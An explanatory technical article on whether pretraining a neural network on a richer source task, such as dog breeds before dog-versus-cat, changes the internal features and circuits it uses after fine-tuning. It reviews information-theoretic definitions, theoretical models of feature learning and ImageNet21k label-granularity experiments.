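# Pretraining on a more informative task before fine-tuning, and its effect on a network's internal mechanisms

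## What makes one training task more informative than another

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network produces an answer to each example, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer better. Developers train many networks first on one task, usually one with plenty of data (pretraining), and then continue training them on the task they care about (fine-tuning).

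The first task often requires more of a network than the second. For example, a network might learn to tell poodles from beagles before it is fine-tuned only to tell dogs from cats. It may then be just as accurate on dogs and cats as a network that never saw a breed label, but reach its answers differently. Researchers have looked for that difference in image classifiers, in small networks that do arithmetic, and in language models. In what follows, the source task is the richer first task and the target task is the narrower second one. A transferred model has been trained on both, while a model trained from scratch starts from random weights and sees only the target task.

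### A network that names digits, then sorts them

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, each 28 pixels square. A simple network passes the 784 pixel values through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer has ten outputs, which are converted into a probability for each digit. The training algorithm penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit, so a confident mistake receives a large penalty. After enough passes through the images, the network can classify digits in handwriting that was not in the training set.

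Now the task changes to "odd or even". This needs two outputs instead of ten, so the experimenter replaces the last layer with a new one that has two outputs and random weights, then resumes training with the new labels. Experimenters differ in how they treat the layers below. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) describes the common method of copying the lower layers and training the higher ones from random weights. Other experimenters freeze the copied layers or train all the weights.

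Activations are the numbers that the layers pass along, and the pattern of activations at a given layer is the network's representation of the image. A feature is a property of the image that the representation encodes, such as the presence of a closed loop. Often a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of activations that is higher when the image contains a loop than when it doesn't. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that performs one identifiable function, such as combining "loop at the top" and "straight stem below" into evidence for a 9.

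Two networks could classify digits as odd or even equally well using different methods. One could identify the digit and then look up whether it is odd. The other could add up clues without identifying the digit (a loop at the bottom suggests a 6 or an 8, so it counts towards "even"). Real networks do use methods that nobody planned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that reverse-engineers networks, describes a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. A person might use simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

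### The strict sense

In the strict sense, one task is more informative than another if, on the same inputs, its answer determines the other task's answer but not vice versa. For example, a digit's identity determines whether it is odd, but knowing only that it is odd leaves five possible digits.

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by whether one serves a decision-maker better than another in every possible decision. According to his theorem, as stated in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014), one source is more informative than another exactly when processing the first can reproduce the second. If the first source is a digit label, this processing is a lookup table with ten rows, one for each digit.

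Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, brought a measure of this kind to neural networks. They take one set of inputs with two sequences of labels, Z for the source task and Y for the target task, and count how often each pair of labels occurs together. From the counts they compute the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), the average uncertainty about the target label that remains for someone who already has the source label. The strict sense then amounts to two conditions:

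H(Y|Z) = 0 and H(Z|Y) > 0.

The second condition rules out tasks that only rename the labels. Replacing the ten digits with ten letters, for example, does not make the task more informative, because each digit determines its letter and each letter determines its digit.

Tran and colleagues also proved a bound. Suppose a network has learned the source task as well as it can, and the experimenter freezes its representation and trains only a new final classifier on the target labels. Write l for the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Then

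l(target) ≥ l(source) − H(Y|Z).

The proof builds a classifier that, for digits, adds up the probabilities of the odd digits and of the even digits. If a network is shown a 3 and gives probability 0.6 to "3", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "8", then "odd" gets a probability of 0.9. Grouping can only help here, because mistaking a 3 for a 5 still gives the right answer to whether the digit is odd or even. In the opposite direction, from odd-or-even to digits, the subtracted term is log₂(5) = 2.32 bits, which makes the guarantee weak.

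The bound concerns only performance on the training data and assumes a frozen representation, whereas many experiments let the copied weights change. It also covers only the score, so two networks can both satisfy it with entirely different circuits. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) later extended the approach to tasks whose inputs differ as well as their labels. In that extension, the conditional entropy is one of several terms.

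### Why counting bits is not enough

A simpler way to rank tasks is by how many bits each label carries. A label with n equally frequent values carries log₂(n) bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. A digit label carries log₂(10) = 3.32 bits and an odd-or-even label carries 1. The difference of 2.32 bits is the uncertainty that remains about the digit once it is known to be odd. The bit count agrees with the strict sense for these two tasks, but not for some other labels of the same images.

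| Label on each image | Possible values | Bits per label | Does it determine odd or even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 1 | It is the target |
| Digit | 10 | 3.32 | Yes, for any image |
| Thickness of the pen stroke, in ten equal groups | 10 | 3.32 | No |
| Unique serial number | 60,000 | 15.87 | Only for the 60,000 images that have one |

Stroke thickness has as many bits as the digit but is nearly useless for the target task. Neither label determines the other, so neither ranks above the other. Comparing amounts of information can also mislead in subtler ways. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) discusses pairs of signals in which one carries at least as much information about the input as the other, for every distribution of inputs, yet is less useful to some decision-maker.

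Serial numbers are a problem case because they also satisfy the formula. Each number occurs once, so within the training set it determines whether the digit is odd, and H(Y|Z) is zero. A network that had memorised all 60,000 numbers could look up the right answer for every training image, and the bound would hold, but the lookup would not work for new images. Tran and colleagues assume that the network does not overfit, meaning that its success on the training data carries over to new data, and serial numbers violate that assumption. "Determines" therefore has to mean "determines by a rule that also holds for new images".

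Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) make the same point about training in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*. If every image has its own label, a network can only learn "frivolous details" that distinguish the pictures, and they measured a high error when they trained with such labels. Useful source tasks have fewer labels than this, but still divide the images more finely than the target task does, and by differences that matter to that task.

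### Which source tasks qualify

Three kinds of source task meet the strict definition. The most studied kind uses finer labels, such as breeds, which determine species, which in turn determine broader groups. The second kind includes written intermediate steps. A network might first learn to answer 47 × 36 with "282, 1410, 1692" (the two partial products and their sum) and later with "1692" alone. The long answer contains the short one but can't be recovered from it, since 94 × 18 is also 1692 and has different partial products. The third kind adds prediction targets. For example, the network first learns to report both whether a handwritten number is odd or even and how the handwriting slants, and the experimenter later drops the slant.

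A task that asks for intermediate steps is more informative only if it also asks for the final answer. An intermediate result alone can leave the answer largely undetermined, even when the computation must pass through it. An experiment described below depends on this distinction.

Much work uses "more informative" more loosely, sometimes to mean that a task uses broader data. In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of the language model BERT only to identify single missing tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned it to classify texts. The strict definition does not apply here, because no rule leads from the missing word to the category of some other text. People call the pretraining task more informative because they judge that predicting words in an encyclopedia requires more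 knowledge of language than sorting texts into categories, which is plausible but has not been calculated.

The other loose sense is more structured data, meaning sequences from a formal language, a simple algorithm or some other process with built-in regularities. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied a target task of tracking the result of a series of reorderings of three objects, for which language models tend to learn one of two mechanisms. Models that first learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, generated at random from four "topics", always ended up with the same one of the two. The paper also tested a source task with less information than the target. Models had to report only whether the current ordering was odd or even (1 bit), while the target has six possible orderings (2.58 bits). The paper concludes that a well-chosen intermediate task can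 push a model towards either mechanism. A source task can evidently steer a network's internals without being richer than the target, so a difference between two networks does not by itself show that extra information caused it.

### The comparison behind the experiments

The basic experiment compares the internals of two networks of the same design, one trained on the source task and then the target task, the other trained only on the target task from random weights. The experimenter first checks that they perform equally well on the target task, because otherwise any internal difference might only reflect a difference in performance. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, made this kind of comparison with GPT-2, an early language model, on a decision task from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained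 representations, especially in later layers, while the model trained from scratch developed more task-specific mechanisms. The source task was ordinary text prediction, so the result applies to the loose sense of "more informative".

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) gives a cleaner example. Its networks receive the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of the left and right targets. They must choose the side whose target matches the dominant colour. The experimenters shuffle the target colours on every trial, so the network needs the dominant colour to find the correct side but cannot find it from that colour alone. Networks trained from scratch ended with almost no information about the dominant colour in their last layer. Networks that first spent 20 passes through the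 data learning to report the dominant colour kept some of that information in the last layer, where the target task didn't need it. In versions with more than two colours, every network reached zero training error, but the pretrained networks did worse on new data, and longer pretraining made them worse still. The source task provides an intermediate result but not the answer, so it isn't more informative in the strict sense.

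*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that plain fine-tuning can leave the mechanisms a network acquired in pretraining unchanged. The exception was a network that had learned during pretraining to ignore everything natural in the images. Its mechanisms had to change because it had learned nothing that it could reuse in fine-tuning.

Experimenters need to set up the model trained from scratch as carefully as the transferred one. Kleinman and colleagues also trained an image classifier only on whether an image's class number, from ten classes of photographs, was odd or even. This is about the closest published work gets to the digit example. The network never received the ten class labels, yet information about them built up in its last layer early in training and later faded. The information stayed when the learning rate (the size of each weight change) was small or when each step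 used a large batch of images. An experimenter who compares one transferred model with one trained from scratch could therefore get a different result by changing a setting that has nothing to do with transfer.

The transferred model has also had more training in total. Hong and colleagues controlled for this in one experiment by training the baseline in the same two stages, with coarse labels both times, and this baseline beat one that trained only once. Chance also matters. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, found some pairs of networks that performed comparably despite having uncorrelated weights, and others that performed clearly differently despite having weights more than 99.9% correlated. Comparing raw weights is therefore a poor way to tell whether two networks work alike.

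### Ways of looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity off a network's activations. For example, a probe could identify a digit from the activations of a network that outputs only whether the digit is odd or even. Kleinman and colleagues measure the information a probe recovers by subtracting its average error, in bits, from the initial uncertainty about that quantity. A perfect digit probe scores 3.32 bits, and one that can recover only whether the digit is odd or even scores 1. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

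Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with zero or an average value, and measuring what the network can no longer do. If accuracy falls sharply on 9s but not on other digits, the component was involved in recognizing 9s.

Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the network on a 3, stores the activations at one location, and inserts them at the same location while the network processes an 8. If the answer flips from "even" to "odd", the activations at that location carry information that determines the answer.

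Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the input's pixels or the network's components. Many use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part changed slightly.

Measures of representational similarity compare two whole networks. The experimenter shows both networks the same images, records which images produce similar activations in each, and checks how closely the two records agree. This avoids matching individual units, since unit 12 in one network, for example, has no particular counterpart in the other.

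### Early work on transfer

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) calls pretraining a long-standing technique and cites work from 2006 and 2014, but experiments with reused weights go back to the 1980s. Gale Martin, in 1988, was among those who tried what later became known as literal transfer, using the final weights from one task as the starting weights for another. The results were often worse than from a random start. In 1992 Pratt, in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, offered a diagnosis and a remedy. Each unit in the first hidden layer of her networks draws a dividing line through the space of inputs (a hyperplane, when there are many dimensions). Some of the lines that a network learned on the source task are useful for the target and some are not, and Pratt borrowed a measure from decision-tree learning to tell which:

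IM = H(class) − H(class | side of the line).

Each hidden unit's source weights define a line that divides the target examples. Pratt's algorithm measured how much information an example's side of the line gives about its class, and rescaled the weights in proportion. Useful lines kept large weights, lines below a cutoff got small ones, and the output layer started with random weights. She tested the algorithm on seven transfers, including vowel recognition from female to male speakers and heart-disease diagnosis from Hungarian to Swiss patients, with 100 runs per task for each method. The rescaled networks learned faster than randomly initialised ones on six of the seven tasks and equally fast on the other, and they reached the same final accuracy. Literal transfer, which copies the source weights unchanged, was significantly less accurate than a random start.

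Most of Pratt's source tasks involved the same question as their targets but about different people, so they were not richer. Her measure applies to individual pieces of a trained network, while Tran and colleagues' applies to whole tasks. She measured speed and accuracy rather than mechanism, but she explained the failure of literal transfer by what happens inside the network. The rule that updates the weights does not scale its steps to their size, and it contains a factor that shrinks when weights are large, so a dividing line with large weights barely moves. In one simulation, a network with such a line needed about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with 600 from a random start and 390 with rescaling. Some lines from the source task stayed in place even though they did not help separate the target data.

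## What theory predicts about the features a network learns and keeps

Pratt's experiments leave open which features a transferred model builds during the source task and which of those it still uses after training on the target task. Researchers have partly answered both questions mathematically, in networks much simpler than the ones people deploy.

### Common features and rare ones

Hong and colleagues start from how often a feature appears in the training images. Most dogs share some visible trait that cats lack, such as the shape of their ears, so when a network is trained to separate dogs from cats, that trait appears in nearly every picture of a dog. The traits of a single breed are just as visible but appear in fewer pictures. In an earlier version of this work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) had noticed that image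 classifiers pretrained on coarse labels already classified most images correctly, and that finer labels added small gains. They suspected that these gains came from a minority of difficult images.

Their "hierarchical multi-view" model makes this precise. An image is a list of patches, each a vector of d numbers. There are two classes, such as dog and cat, each with k subclasses, such as poodle. Each class has one common feature, and each subclass has one of its own. All features are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. An easy image of a poodle has several patches with the dog feature, about as many with the poodle feature, and noise everywhere else. In a hard image, noise replaces the dog feature, a few patches contain a faint trace of the cat feature, and one patch contains much stronger noise. A close-up of an animal's fur would be a hard image because the ears are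 out of frame.

The network has one layer of units that scan every patch. Its output for class c is

F_c(X) = Σ_r Σ_p max(0, ⟨w_{c,r}, x_p⟩ + b_{c,r}),

where x_p is a patch, w_{c,r} holds the weights of unit r for that class, b_{c,r} is an offset, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A unit stays at zero unless a patch resembles its weights closely enough.

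Hong and colleagues train this network on easy images only and prove two results for large d. With coarse labels, the test error shrinks towards zero on easy images but stays above a fixed constant on hard ones for any number of training steps polynomial in d. With subclass labels, the test error shrinks towards zero on both. The coarse-label result requires the number of subclasses to grow at least as fast as a power of log d, and the subclass result requires that number not to exceed d^0.4.

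The proof tracks individual units. At random initialization, a few units line up with each feature, and these groups are about equally strong for every feature, so any imbalance at the end comes from training. Training strengthens a unit when an image contains its feature and the network is still unsure of the answer. With coarse labels, every dog image strengthens the dog-feature units, but only one in k strengthens the poodle-feature units, so they grow about k times more slowly. Growth becomes very slow once the network is confident. By then the response to the common feature has reached order log d, while the response to a subclass feature is only of order (log d)/k, which tends to zero as k grows.

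Subclass labels remove the imbalance. The network has a separate "poodle" output, and every image labeled "poodle" contains both the dog feature and the poodle feature, so the units for the two features grow at similar rates.

### Two classes of ten breeds

Suppose a network learns to label images as "dog" or "cat", and the images show ten dog breeds and ten cat breeds, all equally common. With the usual logarithmic loss, the error signal at the correct output is 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. Once the dog feature alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the signal left for every other feature is 0.01. The poodle units receive that signal from only one dog image in ten.

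Suppose the cat output stays at zero. To give "dog" a probability of 0.99 on an image with both the dog and poodle features, the network then needs a dog output of ln(99) = 4.6. If the response to the dog feature has grown ten times as fast as the response to the poodle feature, the dog feature contributes 4.18 of this and the poodle feature 0.42. A poodle picture without the dog feature therefore has a dog output of only 0.42, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.60. Some noise and a trace of the cat feature can easily reverse the answer. More training helps slowly, since doubling both responses would take roughly a hundred times as many steps and raise the 0.60 only to 0.70.

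Under fine labels, the dog feature rules out the cats but leaves ten breeds. A network that relies on it alone can give the right breed a probability of at most 0.1 on average, so the error signal is still 0.9. Strengthening the dog feature doesn't help, because each poodle image pushes its weight in the poodle output up by 0.9, while images of the nine other breeds push it down by 0.1 each, which cancels out. Only breed features can reduce the loss. To reach 0.99 against nine other breeds, the poodle feature must add ln(891) = 6.8 to the poodle output. On the hard image, the poodle output still gets this 6.8 while the cat outputs stay near zero, so it takes much more noise to reverse the answer.

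Ten breeds is only an illustration, since the theorem concerns a limit in which both d and the number of subclasses grow.

### What the proof assumes

The model's features are all perpendicular and equally strong, whereas real breeds share traits, and some traits are easier to see than others. The labels contain no errors. The weights between the units and the outputs are frozen at 1, so the network can't learn to rely more on one unit than another. The experimenter tunes the offsets by hand. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy images exaggerates the effect. They also leave open another explanation, that fine labels might make the loss easier for the training algorithm to reduce.

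The proof has no fine-tuning stage, which is a more important gap for transfer. Hong and colleagues get a dog-or-cat answer from the network trained on breeds by comparing the highest of its ten dog outputs with the highest of its ten cat outputs and choosing the larger. The theorem therefore compares two networks straight after their first training. It does not establish that rare features survive further training on coarse labels, or that a fine-tuned network keeps using them.

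The arithmetic above gives some reason to expect pretrained features to survive fine-tuning, because a network that is already 99% confident receives too little signal to change much. But fine-tuning usually begins with a new, random output layer, which makes the early error signals large. The same group's ImageNet experiments did include fine-tuning, and their accuracies fit the predicted benefit but do not show which features the networks used.

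### Which features fine-tuning reuses

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyse the stage that Hong and colleagues leave out. When a target task has few examples, many settings of the weights fit them perfectly, and the starting weights influence which setting training reaches. Their theory applies to any pair of tasks with the same inputs, so the source task need not be richer in the strict sense.

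The simplest case is a diagonal linear network, in which each input number is a feature with its own path to the output. The network multiplies each feature by a weight w and then by a second weight v, and adds up the results. A feature's overall coefficient is β = vw, and a second path with the opposite sign allows negative coefficients. Such a network can only compute weighted sums, but it learns differently from a model with one weight per feature because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight in its path. A path with two tiny weights therefore learns slowly at first.

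Lippl and Lindsey train the network on the source task from nearly zero weights until it fits exactly. They then reset the second weights to a constant γ and train on the target task, again to an exact fit. Of all the coefficients that fit the target data, this procedure finds those with the smallest value of

Σ_d a_d · q(2β_d / a_d), where a_d = |β_d(source)| + γ²

and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

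The sum penalizes each feature by an amount that depends on how strongly the source task used it. The table gives the penalty for a target coefficient of 1, and how much the total penalty falls if two equally good features have coefficients of one half each instead.

| Feature after the source task | a | Price of a coefficient of 1 | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0.93 | 48% |
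| Weak | 0.1 | 4.19 | 29% |
| Unused, with γ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 17.81 | 8% |

The penalty for using a new feature is about 19 times that for using a strong old one, so the network reuses old features where it can. Splitting the answer among strong old features nearly halves the penalty, so the network uses many of them. Earlier work calls this the lazy regime. Splitting the answer among previously unused features reduces the penalty only slightly, so the network uses a small number of new ones. This is the rich regime, which also describes networks trained from small random weights. Lippl and Lindsey identify a third regime between these two, nested feature selection, in which old features still have a much smaller penalty than new ones but splitting the answer reduces it less. In this regime, the network uses only a few of its old features.

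Reuse and selectivity trade off exactly. Lippl and Lindsey measure the percentage change in the penalty when the target coefficient grows by 1%, and again when the source coefficient does. The two numbers always add to 1. They are close to 2 and −1 for strong old features, and close to 1 and 0 for new features. In the diagonal network, this follows from the formula when γ is negligible, since doubling both coefficients doubles the penalty.

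If the same regimes hold for a classifier pretrained on breeds, its target mechanism would combine ear shape with many breed features in the lazy regime. In the nested regime, it might use ear shape alone, much like a model trained from scratch. The outcome would depend partly on the size of the pretrained weights, which is unrelated to how informative the source labels were.

A network can stop using a feature without erasing it. In the diagonal network, the update to each weight is a common error signal multiplied by the other weight, which keeps w² − v² constant during fine-tuning. If the first weight, w, starts large and the second, v, starts near zero, w can grow but can hardly shrink. A probe of the hidden activations would therefore still find the old feature even if the output no longer depended on it. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step,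 would stop w² − v² from staying constant.

Networks with a hidden layer of nonlinear units are harder to analyse. For these, Lippl and Lindsey assume that fine-tuning fits the target data with the smallest total squared change in the weights:

Σ_h ‖w_h − w_h(source)‖² + (v_h − γ_h)².

They use this quantity as a stand-in, though gradient descent need not minimise it. Here a unit can also turn, meaning its input weights can come to favour a somewhat different direction. The penalty then depends on how far the unit has turned and on its strength before and after. Even slight turning pushes the network towards selecting few features, so the nested regime can arise without any adjustment of the weights.

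Training on both tasks at once produces a different price list. In the diagonal network, the solution with the smallest weights minimises

2 Σ_d √(β_d(source)² + β_d(target)²).

Adding a target coefficient of 1 to a feature that already has a source coefficient of 1 adds 2(√2 − 1) = 0.83 to the penalty, while a new feature adds 2. The ratio is 2.4, compared with 19 in the sequential example. Joint training therefore favours reuse less strongly in this network, and its nested regime is much narrower.

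Lippl and Lindsey tested these predictions by generating data from known features. When the two tasks shared 20 or 30 of their 40 features, sequential and joint training both needed fewer target examples than training from scratch. Both also outperformed retraining only the second layer, so the networks were learning new features as well as reusing old ones. When the target needed only a few of the source task's features, sequentially trained diagonal networks gained little from this until Lippl and Lindsey shrank the pretrained weights before fine-tuning. Sequentially trained nonlinear networks gained without the shrinking, but jointly trained ones did not. Lippl and Lindsey say they had seen the result in nonlinear networks before deriving the formula, so it supports the theory less strongly than their other results do.

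In another experiment, the source and target features were similar but not identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9). Sequential training helped because a unit can turn from the old direction to the new one. A jointly trained network has to fit both tasks at once and gives each direction its own unit. Joint training beat training from scratch only when target examples were scarce.

In one experiment, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was pretrained on 98 categories of small photographs and fine-tuned on the remaining two. The source task was "more informative" only in the loose sense, because its labels described different pictures from the target's. Shrinking the pretrained weights improved accuracy on the target task. After fine-tuning, the representation also varied along fewer directions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining, as nested selection predicts. A vision transformer,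 a more recent design, showed the same signs without any shrinking and did worse when its weights were scaled up or down. The theory of shallow networks doesn't explain why the two designs differ.

### Features that pretraining misses

Fine-tuning can reuse only the features that pretraining has learned. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) argues that supervised pretraining can permanently miss features that a later task needs, even with unlimited data and even when that data includes the later task.

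The counterexample has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂, and four kinds of example. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest point. If that point is (−1, 0), the rule "positive when φ₁ is above 0.5" classifies the other three correctly. A network biased towards using few features then learns φ₁ but not φ₂.

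Suppose the target task is one of the populations in the mixture, with half its examples at (0, 1) and a quarter at each positive point. A network trained directly on this population can learn φ₂ and classify every example correctly. For the pretrained network, all the negatives are at φ₁ = 0 with positives on both sides, so no single threshold on φ₁ does better than 75%.

The word "permanently" applies only if fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network can do no more than recombine what it already computes, as Yang and colleagues argue. With enough target data and large enough updates, a network might still learn φ₂. They also assume that pretraining ends with some errors left, because a network that fitted the whole mixture perfectly would have had to learn both features.

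In the same example, suppose that each of the four points has its own label during pretraining. These labels determine whether a point is positive or negative, so the source task is more informative in the strict sense. A network with only φ₁ could not tell (0, 1) from (0, −1), whereas one with both features can classify all four points with a linear output layer. To succeed at the source task, the network must therefore learn the feature it previously missed. This agrees with Hong and colleagues, whose networks also learn little beyond what helps predict their labels. Finer labels lead a network to learn a missing feature if they separate inputs by that feature.

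Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on real networks that used ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The experimenters trained four ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet from different random starts, joined their representations, and trained a new output layer for iNaturalist. The combination reached 46.6% accuracy on iNaturalist, compared with 37.3% for a single network with as many weights. On ImageNet, the two scored about the same, at 78.2% and 77.6%. The single network evidently lacked features that were useful for iNaturalist but would have added little on ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 labels do not determine the iNaturalist species, so this is a failure of broad pretraining and doesn't contradict the theorem about finer labels.

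Yang and colleagues also compared networks under a fixed training budget. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each reached 46.2% on iNaturalist when combined, while one network trained for 450,000 steps reached 33.7%. This comparison is less controlled because the five networks pass five times as many activations to the new output layer.

### Measuring how much a label can teach

These results raise the question of how to choose a source task before training on it. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) measure how informative labels are by the comparisons they answer. They represent each image as a point in a space, with a central point for each class, and consider questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?". Each answer provides at most one bit of information.

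A hard label names one class. A soft label gives every class a probability, for example "most likely a dog, possibly a wolf". In their setup, the soft label determines the hard one but not the reverse, which meets the strict definition. For n images and k equally common classes, they count

hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

answers, out of 3·C(n + k, 3) possible questions, where C(n + k, 3) is the number of ways to choose three points from the images and class centres. With 100 images of the cats and dogs above, the formulas give the following.

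| Labels | Comparisons settled | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat, hard | 5,100 | 1.0% |
| Dog or cat, soft | 10,000 | 1.9% |
| Twenty breeds, hard | 11,400 | 1.4% |
| Twenty breeds, soft | 118,000 | 14.0% |

By this count, moving from two hard labels to twenty roughly doubles the information, and softening the twenty labels multiplies that by ten. The count does not distinguish comparisons that depend on rare features from those that depend on common ones, which is the distinction that matters in Hong and colleagues' theorem. It also leaves out anything a network can infer from the images themselves.

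In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues recovered the hidden positions more accurately when the labels settled a larger share of the questions. Soft labels had the largest advantage with few images and many classes. They then tested labels from people on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 80 training images per class, the classifiers' average loss was 1.80 with hard labels and 1.67 with soft labels built from about 50 people's votes per image. Artificially softened labels, which spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes and add no information about the image, gave a loss of 1.71, so most of the improvement in that test came from softness itself. However, the advantage of the people's soft labels over hard ones grew on images less like the training set. All of these classifiers trained once, with no later target task.

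Other measures are defined relative to a specific target task. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, estimate how much indirect labels reduce uncertainty about the target task. Their estimates correlated well with actual performance on finding names in text and answering questions. Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, study when a learner can succeed using labels that only share some information with the correct ones. Both papers concern performance and do not address what happens inside the network.

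A newer proposal takes the learner's limited computing power into account. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, look for the program P that describes the data X most briefly, counting both the program's own length and the bits needed to encode whatever it fails to predict:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

among programs that run within a time limit T. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, meaning the structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The second term is the part that looks random to such a learner. They also define a version for labels given images, in which the program has to predict only the labels.

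Separating structure from randomness deals with the problem that serial numbers posed for bit counts. If someone numbers 60,000 images at random, no short program predicts the numbers, and storing the whole list takes about as many bits as it saves. Nearly all the bits in each label therefore count as random, and the epiplexity is close to zero.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a network. The quick method takes the loss on each new batch, subtracts the loss the finished network would have on that batch, and adds up the differences over the whole run. If a network's loss averages half a bit per label above its final value over the first 20,000 labels and then levels off, the estimate is 10,000 bits. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long, and the two usually rank datasets similarly.

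They tried the measure on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under each of three rules, which are almost equally simple to write down. Under a rule that produces repeating patterns, the loss quickly reached its minimum, so the estimated epiplexity was small. Under a chaotic rule, the loss never fell, and the epiplexity was again small. Under the third rule, which produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling for a long time and the epiplexity was high.

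The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or the reverse. The moves determine the board, so with the first order the network can calculate the board fairly directly. With the second, it has to work out how a game could have led to the given position. Loss and estimated epiplexity were both higher with the second order, but the gap disappeared when the computing budget was small. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order makes the network develop a richer representation of the board, though they infer this from loss curves rather than from the network's activations.

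Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee useful transfer, because the measure does not depend on the target task. For example, a network can learn to compute stroke thickness from the pixels, so stroke-thickness labels contain real structure, but they are nearly useless for the odd-or-even task.

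## Image classifiers trained on fine labels before coarse ones

If the theorem about common and rare features holds for real photographs, a classifier pretrained on finer labels should make fewer errors on a coarser task. Hong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet21k, which has 12.7 million training images and 21,843 labels. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with specific categories such as dog breeds below broader ones.

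### The same images under six sets of labels

Hong and colleagues used the tree to make six versions of one source task. The finest version kept every image's original label, and the other five replaced each label with the category one, two, four, six or nine steps further up the tree. They trained a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on each version for 90 passes through the images. The target task was ImageNet1k, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. They either fine-tuned the whole network on it for eight passes or froze the representation and trained only a new output layer.

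| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with a frozen representation |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% |

A network trained only on ImageNet1k reached 77.91%, 4.6 points below the network pretrained on the finest labels. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of more data, because ImageNet21k has about ten times as many images. Hong and colleagues also took the baseline figure from the original vision transformer paper, where the network made 300 passes through ImageNet1k. Even so, it processed only about a third as many images in total as the pretrained networks did.

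Comparisons within the table keep the images fixed, so they isolate the effect of the labels. Increasing the number of labels from 2,281 to 21,843 adds 2.25 points, and increasing it from 38 to 21,843 adds almost ten. Extra images with coarse labels helped very little, and the network pretrained on 519 labels finished slightly below the baseline.

The lower three rows test something different from the upper three because 519 labels are fewer than the target's 1,000, so those networks had to learn distinctions in fine-tuning that pretraining had not required. Even the upper rows fit the strict definition only loosely, since the target task uses a different set of images. Each row also comes from a single pretraining run, because one run occupied 64 of Google's TPU chips for up to two days.

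The gap between networks pretrained on fine and coarse labels depended heavily on how far fine-tuning could move the weights. The networks pretrained on 21,843 and on 38 labels were 27 points apart at the lowest learning rate that Hong and colleagues tried, but less than 9 points apart at the highest. The three networks pretrained on the coarsest labels all did best at the highest rate, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap further.

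### A coarse question about the same images

Another of their experiments comes much closer to the strict definition. The target task was to say whether an ImageNet21k image shows a living thing, which the original label determines. Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same images. The network pretrained on all 21,843 labels misclassified 6.56% of new images, compared with 7.55% for the one pretrained on 38 labels and 7.90% for one trained on the living-thing question in both stages. Pretraining on the finest labels therefore reduced errors by about a sixth, though there was again only one pretraining run per level.

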